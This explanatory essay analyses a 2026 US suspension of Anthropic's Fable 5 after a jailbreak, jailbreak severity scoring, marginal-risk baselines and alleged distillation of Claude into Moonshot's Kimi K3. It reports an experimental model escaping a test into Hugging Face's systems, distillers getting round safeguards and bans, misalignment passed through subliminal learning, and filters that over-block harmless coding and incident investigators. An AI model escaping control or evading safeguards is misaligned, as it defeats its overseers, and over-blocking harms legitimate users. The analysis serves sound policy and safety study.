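Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 in its first days and found a jailbreak. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic, and that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

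Officials phoned Anthropic the next day at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic did not take them down, and shortly after 5 p.m. it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to offer either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including its foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone that evening. When its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick to discuss what the letter meant, Lutnick told him taking the models offline was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

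| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Selected partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | US organisations on an approved list |
| 30 June | Nobody yet, though the government lifted the controls | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with talks on adding more |

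Fatimah (2026) reports in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that the approved list had more than 100 companies and institutions. Anthropic described them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

### The tests on rival models

Amazon's researchers had used prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic lists for the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

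Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and it does not say how many attempts each model needed. But others who knew the research agreed with the result. An open letter signed by dozens of security professionals, quoted in Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic’s Models Are Offline* (2026), lists GPT-5.5, two Claude models and Kimi as able to do the same. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask.

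Officials described the jailbreak as much more serious, telling Fox Business that it opened up the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic's tests don't quite refute this, because they show only that rivals could match the examples in the report, which are just what Amazon's researchers happened to get. If the same jailbreak also worked on harder tasks, Fable 5 might have done things that Kimi K2.7 could not. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models. The public evidence favours Anthropic, but only because the government has published none of its own.

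### The reasons officials gave

Many of the reasons concerned Anthropic's behaviour. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Amodei had dismissed the jailbreak and refused to fix it (Albergotti, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, 2026). In *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a senior official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Others complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that the company had not honoured an executive order of 2 June, which set up a voluntary scheme for showing the government new models before release. People close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything, and the company said the government had explicitly approved the release.

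Officials also distrusted Anthropic over access to the earlier Mythos model. Some suspected that a group linked to China had used it, and Albergotti's source said this suspicion was part of the reason for the order. Anthropic said that nobody from the White House had raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak.

One official told Axios that the administration did not regard the rival models as national security threats because they fell below the bar that Mythos had set. This argument has some merit, because the possible damage from a jailbreak that defeats a model's safeguards depends on everything the model can do, and Fable 5 could do more than GPT-5.5. But supporting it requires evidence that this jailbreak, or one like it, gave users access to those extra abilities.

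Congress got little more. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, testified in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", not on a phone call. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, according to S&P Global (2026). Several questions remain open:

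- What did the government's tests find? An official told Axios that it had run some, but the results are not public.
- What military use did Lutnick have in mind? Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in countries such as Russia and China, but named no such use for either model.
- Which group with links to China had supposedly used Mythos, and how?
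- Why did Anthropic's first fixes fall short? CAISI and the National Security Agency rejected them, by the official's account. Yet Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers considered both its old and its new safeguards extremely strong.

Without those answers, outsiders can't tell whether the government knew of a danger specific to Fable 5 or reacted to a jailbreak that mattered little. A few days offline while experts checked would be easy to defend in either case, but nineteen days is harder to justify from the public record.

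### The new filter

Fable 5 returned with an extra classifier, which Anthropic trained on the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, to read requests and the model's output and block whatever looks like a dangerous hacking task. The new one blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time.

When Anthropic's new filter blocks a request, the request goes to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could also identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may refuse, but for those vulnerabilities the filter mostly changes which model answers. The filter would help more against someone who hoped to build on the jailbreak to reach abilities that only Fable 5 has.

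Anthropic accepted that the new classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding. Its classifiers already had a deliberately wide "safety margin", so they block requests that are probably innocent in order to miss fewer harmful ones. When harmful requests are rare, this can block many innocent requests for each harmful one. Anthropic has not given its own rates, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 100 out of a million coding requests are malicious, and that a filter blocks 99% of those and 2% of the rest. It stops 99 malicious requests and about 20,000 innocent ones, or roughly 200 innocent for each malicious one.

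Users complained almost immediately. it-daily's *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* collects reports, mainly from Reddit, that the model handed over to Opus when asked to find unused code, or when a file contained a word such as "unsafe" or "hook". Complaints on Reddit can't show how common the problem was, but it did persist. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which describes the situation in September, still tells users to expect frequent switches during routine security work. The cybersecurity classifier is also not among those the page lists as having the lowest false-positive rates.

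### Commitments, defenders and lost monitoring

Along with a filter, the government got promises from Anthropic to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a common industry standard. Some of this continued existing practice, since the company had let government partners test models before release for nearly two years. Still, the order worked as a bargaining tool, as Italy's block of ChatGPT had in 2023.

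The suspension may have affected competitors too. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The formula *s* × *q* doesn't include rivals' reactions, but nobody has shown that the restricted release made GPT-5.6 any safer.

Defenders lost Mythos 5 for two weeks. The signatories of the open letter argued that the government had taken the best models away from the people protecting software, without any real risk to justify it. The damage was probably modest in most places. The order did not cover Anthropic's other models, so Glasswing partners presumably kept Mythos Preview, and many open-source projects already had more reported flaws than they could fix. The filter is likely to hinder defenders more than the suspension did because it is still in place.

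Defenders blocked by such filters can also switch to other models. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* describes a separate incident in which an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the evidence with leading hosted models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack code. The team used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. Filters that block investigators along with intruders push both groups towards models that nobody monitors.

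That loss of monitoring is a reason to doubt that the suspension made misuse less harmful. Anthropic had required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days so it could investigate jailbreaks and shut down attacks. A user who moved to GPT-5.5 came under OpenAI's safeguards, but one who ran Kimi K2.7 on rented or private machines left no record with any AI company. *q* was therefore about 1 for the abilities in Amazon's report, or higher where monitoring had ended, and well below 1 for any abilities that only Fable 5 had. Neither Anthropic nor the government has published figures on where users went.

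### Four criteria for a jailbreak's severity

Anthropic and the government had argued over how bad the jailbreak was without an agreed way to measure it. Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a method for scoring jailbreaks on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, offer the attacker the same help | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even an expert |
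| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

The four scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the level if they think the sum understates the danger, but may not lower it. If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, Anthropic stops scoring and classes it as level 0, or "Informational", however easy it is to find and use.

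The score therefore depends on whether other tools can do the same thing. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have scored high. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

Anthropic found in its own tests that the jailbreak in Amazon's report added no capability, so the jailbreak would be level 0. The company was not neutral in designing the scale, which gives no weight to the incident that led to the suspension of its best model. But officials could use the scale against Anthropic by producing one output from the jailbroken Fable 5 that no rival model could match.

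A harder problem is that a baseline can move for good or bad reasons. Log4Shell became less dangerous because defenders learned to find it and repaired their systems. Suppose instead that a jailbreak scores high in July because only Fable 5 can do the task. In August, another developer publishes an open-weight model that can do it as well. The jailbreak's score falls to zero, although attackers are now better off and nobody has repaired anything. The lower score correctly reflects that fixing the jailbreak would achieve less than before, but it doesn't mean the danger has passed.

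Fable 5's safeguards likewise depend on what other models can do, which changes over time. Anthropic wants them to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss, but to allow much of the other vulnerability searching because defenders need it. It aims to block exploit building regardless of what rival models can do.

### The dispute over baselines

Anthropic made a similar argument about the whole model on the day of the shutdown. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, it argued that its safeguards made Fable 5's risks comparable to those of "existing models already deployed across the industry". If so, suspending Fable 5 did little to reduce the risk, because offering it had added little.

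Many developers had already written such comparisons into their safety policies. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found them at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, the company might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of ability without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI set more conditions. It would have to confirm rigorously what the rival had done, announce the change to its own safeguards, and remain more protective than the rival.

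The idea behind these clauses is sound. A precaution costs money and turns away legitimate users, and it adds no safety if attackers simply switch to a rival model. Relative risk is also easier to assess than total risk. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) defends relative assessment when nobody can establish the right answer because outcomes take too long to appear or cost too much to check. An organisation can still compare a new AI system with the process it would replace. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise favours marginal risk for existing dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks.

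However, the defence in *MARIA* does not carry over to competitors. When a new system replaces an old process, the old risk disappears, so total risk does not rise if the new system is no worse. But a new model usually joins its rivals on the market, and their risks remain. Williams and colleagues also note that the argument would sound odd in other industries, since no airline could persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules by pointing out that a competitor had killed more passengers.

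*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a paper from the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML, separates two baselines that developers tend to blur together. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. With a post-AI baseline, every new model can look acceptable while the total risk becomes unacceptable, because each release raises the baseline for the next.

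Suppose a rule allows any model that raises risk by less than 5% over what is already available. Ten successive releases that each add 4.9% would all pass, and together they would raise risk by 61% (1.049¹⁰ ≈ 1.61). A developer whose planned model would add 20% could comply by splitting it into four smaller upgrades. Measuring risk against a fixed pre-AI baseline would show the total increase, however many releases it was spread across.

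Williams and colleagues call this gradual rise the "boiling frog" and distinguish it from a race to the bottom, in which one careless developer lowers its safeguards and the rest quickly follow. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns of the same problem, that each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

### Two equal models

Whether a company's model adds harm when a rival's is available depends on the kind of harm. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, A and B, and criminals use each to do 50 units of harm a year. Suppose also that there are no other substitutes and that criminals who switch between the two do as much harm as before.

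| Share of harmful use that moves (*s*) | Harm after withdrawing A only | Harm after withdrawing B only | Harm after withdrawing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 75 | 0 |

In the first row, each company can truthfully say that its model makes no difference, although the two models together account for all the harm. Meta's February 2025 policy has this problem because it counted a model as a critical risk only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Neither of two equal models would meet that test.

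The first row also requires more than equal ability. Williams and colleagues set out three conditions: attackers must know that the other model can help them, be able to switch easily, and gain nothing from using both. The public argument over Fable 5 helped satisfy the first, since Anthropic and its supporters named the models that could do the same. Switching between hosted models is easy, though running a large open-weight model takes more effort. The third condition is the most doubtful, because one model may be better at finding a flaw and another at exploiting it.

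The argument is much weaker for accidents. If a chatbot encourages delusions in some of its users, a second chatbot with the same fault harms additional people, unless it only takes users from the first. The number of people exposed therefore matters, as it did with GPT-4o, and a rival's bad record does not excuse a developer's own faulty model.

The argument that rivals could do the same fails in a different way for a model that might escape its developers' control. If each of two companies runs an independent 1% risk of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 1.99%, so the second company adds almost as much as the first. Its risk is no more excusable because another company is taking the same one, just as a laboratory that might leak a dangerous virus isn't excused by an equally careless laboratory nearby. Each additional company adds much less when the individual risks are very large.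 At 80% each, two companies create a total risk of 96%, and a third raises it by only 3.2 points, to 99.2%, though that would be a poor reason to let the third go ahead. An additional company also adds less risk if all the companies use similar methods, since they may then succeed or fail together.

Much of the dispute comes from mixing two questions. An estimate of what withdrawing a single model achieves should include rival models in the baseline, because they will still be available afterwards. A decision about how much risk a society should accept, or what rule all developers should follow, should leave them out, because the rule could also change what rivals do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes a related criticism of Microsoft, whose assessments take account of existing open-weight models and so depend on how much risk other companies tolerate.

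The right baseline therefore depends on who is deciding. Anthropic can't withdraw GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7, so its baseline should include both. The US government has power over OpenAI as well as Anthropic, and it could have demanded the same fix from every American developer whose model produced the same results, so its baseline shouldn't treat GPT-5.5's availability as fixed. It should still include Kimi K2.7, because the model's Chinese developer had published the weights and no US order could recall the copies. Kimi had matched everything in Amazon's report, so even suspending every American model would have left those particular abilities available.

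## Kimi K3: can cutting access stop a distilled successor?

No American order could recall Kimi K2.7, and its developer, the Beijing company Moonshot, soon released a stronger model. It launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, fifteen days after Fable 5 came back online. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reports Moonshot's claim that K3 performed "competitively" with Fable 5. Within a week of the launch, the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, meaning that it had trained K3 partly on Fable 5's answers. Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July. If the accusation is true, anyone can now download some of Fable 5's capabilities, and shutting Fable 5 down again would not change that.

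K3 is a strong model by most accounts. It generally beats GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but trails Fable 5 in Moonshot's own benchmarks, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. The Information reported that K3 also ranked first on a coding leaderboard run by the testing company Arena, ahead of Fable 5.

### The accusation and the replies

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, made the accusation on X on 22 July (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). He wrote that Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation of American models, which let it switch quickly between ways of accessing them. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *White House’s Response to China Lacks Confidence in America*, reproduces the statement and objects that Kratsios offered no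 evidence. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, added that sanctions would be "on the table" for Chinese companies that carried out such campaigns.

In September the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI repeated the charge in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They wrote that Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3. Their entry on Moonshot doesn't give the amount or the dates.

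Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically to Kratsios that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes experts who called the accusation "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. The Chinese government calls American accusations of this kind "groundless", according to Fortune (2026). Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, told The Information that K3 challenges the belief that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones.

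These replies address different questions. The copyright objection concerns whether distillation is theft, and it would apply even if Moonshot had collected millions of answers. Angelopoulos doubts that distillation explains K3's quality, which doesn't rule out that Moonshot did some. Only Xian's reply addresses whether Moonshot distilled Fable 5, and he left out the three days in June when the model was also public. He also rebutted a stronger claim than Kratsios had made, namely that Moonshot had trained the whole model on Fable 5.

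### Eighteen days of access to Fable 5

Fable 5 was publicly available for three days in June and again from 1 July, so Moonshot had about 18 days of access to it before launching K3.

Alberto argues that K3 must have finished most of its training before Fable 5 was available. This is very likely right, since K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and two weeks is a short time in training a model that size. He also asks why Moonshot, if it was successfully distilling Fable 5 in July, didn't wait a few more weeks to collect more data. That argument is weaker, because companies have commercial reasons for their launch dates, and Moonshot had a stand at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai the week K3 launched.

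But distillation can begin late in training. Alpaca's fine-tuning on 52,000 answers took three hours. Although K3 has 400 times as many parameters as Alpaca, Moonshot has far more computing power than a university team and could finish a short round of fine-tuning in days or weeks.

Collecting enough answers would not have been the obstacle either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes to Moonshot more than 23 million exchanges with Claude models (each one request and the model's answer) between May and July, an average of about 250,000 a day. At that pace, Moonshot could have gathered as many answers in about five hours as Alpaca's creators used. It could have gathered 750,000 in the three days in June and 4.5 million in all 18 days. These estimates are high for Fable 5 because they assume that Moonshot sent it every request, and Moonshot plainly used other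 Claude models too.

Moonshot would have had almost five weeks to train on any answers it collected in June, but only days to train on most of those it collected in July.

Some answers from "Fable 5" also came from a weaker model, because Anthropic's safeguards diverted certain requests to it. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that in June even professional testers could not readily tell which model had answered. On ProgramBench, a programming test, the fallback rate was 100%. A company that paid for Fable 5 to get its programming ability might therefore have collected many answers from the weaker model.

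So Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers to improve K3 near the end of training, but it could not have built K3 on them. Judging a withdrawal means comparing the K3 that Moonshot released with the K3 it would have released without those answers. K3 would probably still have been very good without them.

### Anthropic's records and the agencies' claim

Anthropic is in the best position to know how much Moonshot used Fable 5, and its September account doesn't clearly support the agencies. Anthropic says the Chinese campaigns it had attributed since February were aimed at its Opus models, which rank below Fable. In one ten-day period, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude, and the vast majority went to Opus. Anthropic also says only one of the misuse cases in its report involved Fable or a Mythos-class model. That case appears to be Z.ai's, since Anthropic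 describes attempts by Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.3, to use Fable and doesn't mention Fable in its account of Moonshot.

Both accounts could be correct. Moonshot might have bought records of other people's conversations with Fable 5, or reached the model through another company's platform, where Anthropic sees less. The description of an internal platform suggests that the government may also have intelligence from inside Moonshot. But the agencies are careless with dates elsewhere in the same document. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, although R1 came out in early 2025 and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August.

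Alberto thinks it much more likely that Moonshot distilled Opus and that officials confused the details. His explanation fits Anthropic's account better than the official version does. He also thinks it unlikely that Moonshot could have reached Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic reports no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5.

Two popular arguments about whether K3 was distilled from Fable 5 are weak. A student model can surpass its teacher if it learns from several teachers and its developer trains it further, so some people were wrong to dismiss distillation just because K3 beats Fable 5 on a few benchmarks. Others see proof of distillation in an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, which Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* notes sometimes called itself Claude. That suggests K2.5's training data contained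 text by Claude, but people have posted a lot of such text online, and K2.5's behavior isn't evidence about Fable 5, which did not exist yet.

There is fairly strong evidence that Moonshot collected Claude's answers on a large scale, although it comes from a competitor whose records outsiders can't check. The evidence that Fable 5 contributed much to K3 is weak. Anthropic could narrow the uncertainty by publishing how many of the 23 million exchanges went to Fable 5 and on which days, as could Moonshot by publishing when it finished K3's training data.

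### How bans leak

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so all of these campaigns got around an existing restriction. The company first described them in February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which reported more than 16 million exchanges from three Chinese developers, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic was reporting much larger numbers.

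| Developer | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 13 million | Not known |
| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Not known |
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Not known |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
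| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |

Moonshot's total in the later period was almost seven times the total Anthropic published in February. Some of the increase may be due to better detection, and the February figures may cover a different length of time. The totals also overstate the amount of training data, because they include requests from customers and, for some developers, ordinary programming work by staff. Still, exposing and banning these companies in February evidently did not stop them.

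Most of the leakage goes through resellers, which hold many accounts and sell access to people Anthropic won't serve. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with distillation requests mixed in with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic bans an account, the reseller loses only a small part of its supply and replaces it. According to Anthropic's September report, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second group of accounts after Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 that it was using. DeepSeek and Xiaomi were sending requests through some of the same accounts.

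A developer can also get a model's answers without querying the model. Some resellers save their customers' conversations and sell them. SenseTime, another Chinese company, trained on conversations it bought this way. The people who typed the questions often don't know that anyone kept them.

Some of Moonshot's customers thought they were using Kimi, but Moonshot was sending their questions to Claude and showing them Claude's answers. One was an engineer at a large Chinese state company. Another, who Anthropic believes was linked to the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a particular person. Neither had tried to get round Anthropic's regional block. The substitution rate *s* usually describes people who look for another route, but here Moonshot moved its customers to the restricted model without telling them.

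The remaining route is to distill from other models. Before it released GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to collect answers about hacking from Fable 5. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, so Z.ai switched to two models whose safeguards its staff judged to be weaker. One was the leading model of another American developer, which Anthropic doesn't name. The other was the older Claude Opus 4.6, which Z.ai used mainly to grade the first model's answers. Fable's safeguards worked, but Z.ai still released an open-weight model with strong hacking abilities in August.

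Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and ban the whole group, and it can require users to prove their identity. The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend that American companies share information, since a campaign spread over several providers may look unremarkable to each one. These measures should make distillation harder, but they also inconvenience honest users, who may have to show identification to use a chatbot.

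### What cutting access changes

Cutting access to a model has separate effects on the answers a rival could still collect, the answers it already has, and the next model it trains.

A complete shutdown stops new collection from that model. The suspension of Fable 5 covered 19 of the 37 days between the model's first release and K3's launch, so it roughly halved the time Moonshot had to collect from it. As far as the public record shows, nobody intended this effect, and legitimate users also lost access for those 19 days. Account bans disrupt legitimate users much less but only reduce collection. Withholding a model from the public works best. Anthropic found no attempts on Mythos Preview, which supports this, though a sufficiently discreet attempt might escape notice.

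Neither a shutdown nor a ban affects answers that a rival has already saved. If the rival needs *M* answers and collects *r* a day, cutting access helps only if it happens in the first *M*/*r* days. At Moonshot's average of 250,000 a day, collecting a million answers takes four days and 10 million takes 40. Nobody outside the companies knows how many answers a model like K3 needs, but Anthropic says its research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The three days in June may therefore have been enough to be useful, and a developer that waits a few months to withdraw its model will almost certainly be too late.

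The agencies suggest that companies subtly alter their model's responses when they suspect distillation, so that a rival would train on worse material. But the agencies also report that Chinese developers test the quality of what they collect to detect such defences. And if a company suspects the wrong customer, a legitimate user gets a deliberately worse answer without being warned.

Cutting access is most promising as a way to slow K3's successor. A developer gains most from a teacher that is better than its own model. By Moonshot's benchmarks, K3 had already overtaken Opus 4.8, so Opus would probably be less useful for training K3's successor than for training K3. Fable 5 and perhaps GPT-5.6 Sol would be more useful. Withdrawing or tightly restricting the few strongest models could therefore slow the next Chinese model even if it came too late to affect the last one. Weaker models would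 still be useful for some jobs. Z.ai, for example, used Opus 4.6 to grade answers.

This changes the earlier calculation of how much time a withdrawal can gain. That calculation took the lag *L*, the time before an equivalent open-weight model appears, as fixed. If losing its teacher delays the rival by *d* months, then

time gained ≤ *L* + *d* − *t*

where *t* is again the number of months before the withdrawal. With a lag of four months and a withdrawal after one, the most a developer can gain is three months if *d* is zero and four if *d* is one.

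The value of *d* is unknown. The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development and say it significantly shortens development times, but they don't say by how many months. If Angelopoulos is right that K3 shows more than skill at copying, *d* could be small. It would also be close to zero if only one American company cut off access, since the agencies say Moonshot distilled models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

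### What a distilled model inherits

The experiments described earlier found that skills pass from teacher to student more easily than facts. Anthropic reports from its own research that a model distilled from a leading one can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contain little about either subject. Anthropic did not include the details in its report, and the finding helps its case against distillation. The finding is still plausible, because a student that learns to work through long problems can apply that skill to whatever its earlier training taught it, including biology.

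If so, a developer can't stop a rival's model from inheriting hacking ability just by blocking dangerous questions. Fable's safeguards kept Z.ai from collecting good answers about hacking, but a rival could still have improved its model's hacking somewhat by collecting answers to ordinary programming questions.

In February Anthropic wrote that distilled models were unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and by September it was saying without qualification that the safeguards do not transfer. The September claim is true of filters, monitoring and account bans, because these are separate systems that run on the provider's computers, and a model trained on the original's answers can't learn them. Such a model can learn to imitate refusals, which are text, as the early imitations of ChatGPT did. But a company that collects only programming and reasoning exchanges will have few refusals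 to train on, and it can delete those it has.

Early reports disagreed about K3's safeguards. The AI Daily Brief collected reactions from people who had tried the model and described it as having almost no visible safeguards, but one of the people it cites, Tyler John, thought K3's biology safeguards were only "a bit less comprehensive" than Fable's. A handful of posts can't settle this. But if K3 does refuse dangerous biology questions, Moonshot either trained it to do so or chose to keep the refusals it had picked up.

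A student can also inherit traits that nobody can see in the training text. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a model instructed to love owls. The researchers had the model write sequences of numbers, removed anything that was not a plain list of numbers, and fine-tuned another copy of the original model on the lists. The copy named owls as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Students trained on number lists from a teacher that the researchers had made misaligned gave disturbing answers to innocent questions, including recommendations of violence.

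The effect depended on a condition that matters a great deal for K3. It appeared when teacher and student started from the same model, or from models with the same initial weights, and generally disappeared otherwise. The mathematics shows why. Suppose both start with the same weights, and training then shifts the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. The teacher's outputs change by about *J*Δ, where *J* is a grid of numbers recording how much each output responds to each weight. In the simplest case, a student that takes one small training step towards those outputs shifts its own weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between the two shifts is

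Δ · *J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|²

which can't be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher and usually moves towards it, whatever the training text is about. If the student starts from different weights, its *J* is different and nothing guarantees any overlap.

Moonshot builds its own models, so there is little reason to expect K3 to have picked up hidden traits from Claude in this way. It could still have picked up attitudes that show in the wording of Claude's answers, since *Imprinting* found that ordinary answers can pass on a teacher's attitude to safety across model families. Hidden traits are a more realistic concern for K3's own descendants. Anyone with the weights can modify K3, use the modified model to write training data, and train another copy of K3 on that data. A fault in the modified model could then spread to the copy even if the data looks harmless.

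### What the developer keeps or removes

A distilled model's developer decides which abilities to strengthen and which to leave out. According to Anthropic, Z.ai sought hacking ability before it released GLM-5.3. Another developer could instead keep material about cyberattacks out of its training data.

That might achieve less than it seems to. In an invented example, a developer's old model scores 30% on a hacking test, and its new model scores 80% without the material but would have scored 90% with it. The developer has given up a sixth of the 60-point improvement, and the new model is still far better at hacking than the old one. Such a result would be likely if the score depends mostly on general programming and reasoning ability, as Anthropic's research on distillation suggests it might.

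If the developer publishes the weights, someone else could train the model on the material that was left out. For a model of K3's size, they would need a suitable set of examples and a great deal of computing power, which few criminals have. Leaving the material out could therefore stop more people than a refusal would, because a jailbreak can get past a refusal but can't supply knowledge the model never learned.

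Anthropic can make Claude's answers harder to collect, and the US government can threaten sanctions, but they can only indirectly influence what Moonshot leaves out of its next model. If Moonshot took no interest in preventing misuse, banning it from using Claude would not make K3's successor any harder to misuse.

### Whether to cut off the successor instead

If access to the teacher model is so hard to control, a government might try to restrict the student model instead. Alberto, citing Bloomberg, writes that Bessent suggested putting pressure on companies that use Chinese AI. In February, Anthropic had made part of the argument for such restrictions, warning that the risk from distilled models "multiplies" if their makers publish the weights, because the abilities then spread beyond any government's control.

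Nearly 200 technology companies, including Proton and the start-up investor Y Combinator, urged the administration not to cut off access to Chinese open-weight models. They argued that a cutoff could cripple the next generation of American start-ups. Chinese models accounted for nearly 60% of American companies' use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many AI models. The share is probably much lower elsewhere, since this figure excludes customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. It still shows that a ban would affect many ordinary businesses.

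Officials were also divided. Wired, as cited by Alberto, reported that the Commerce Department preferred to encourage American companies to develop their own open models. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, criticized open weights much more strongly than Bessent did, warning on X that a world dominated by them could lead to "full AI communism". According to Scientific American, Moonshot has a more mundane reason to give K3 away, since publishing the weights spreads the model far beyond the company's own computers and helps it compete with closed American systems.

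The companies have the better argument if the aim is to reduce misuse. An American ban on K3 would mostly stop American businesses, since they are the most likely to obey it, but they are also the least likely to misuse the model. The ban would not affect attackers abroad or stop Moonshot from collecting Claude's answers. It could still make sense as a punishment, because losing American customers might persuade Moonshot that distillation is unprofitable, although a developer earns little from people who download its model for free.

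Governments could require the companies that host K3 to monitor use and block dangerous requests, as Anthropic does with Claude. This is more practical than a ban and would not take the model away from other users. It could work because K3 is so large that most people will use it through a host. Latent Space estimates that loading the model takes about eight specialised chips, in a server with a six-figure dollar price, and that serving many customers may take 64 or more, with equipment that can cost several million dollars. American firms such as Perplexity and Baseten offered K3 almost as soon as the weights came out. A criminal could still turn to a less careful host abroad, and would not need a host at all once smaller models catch up and can run on a home computer.

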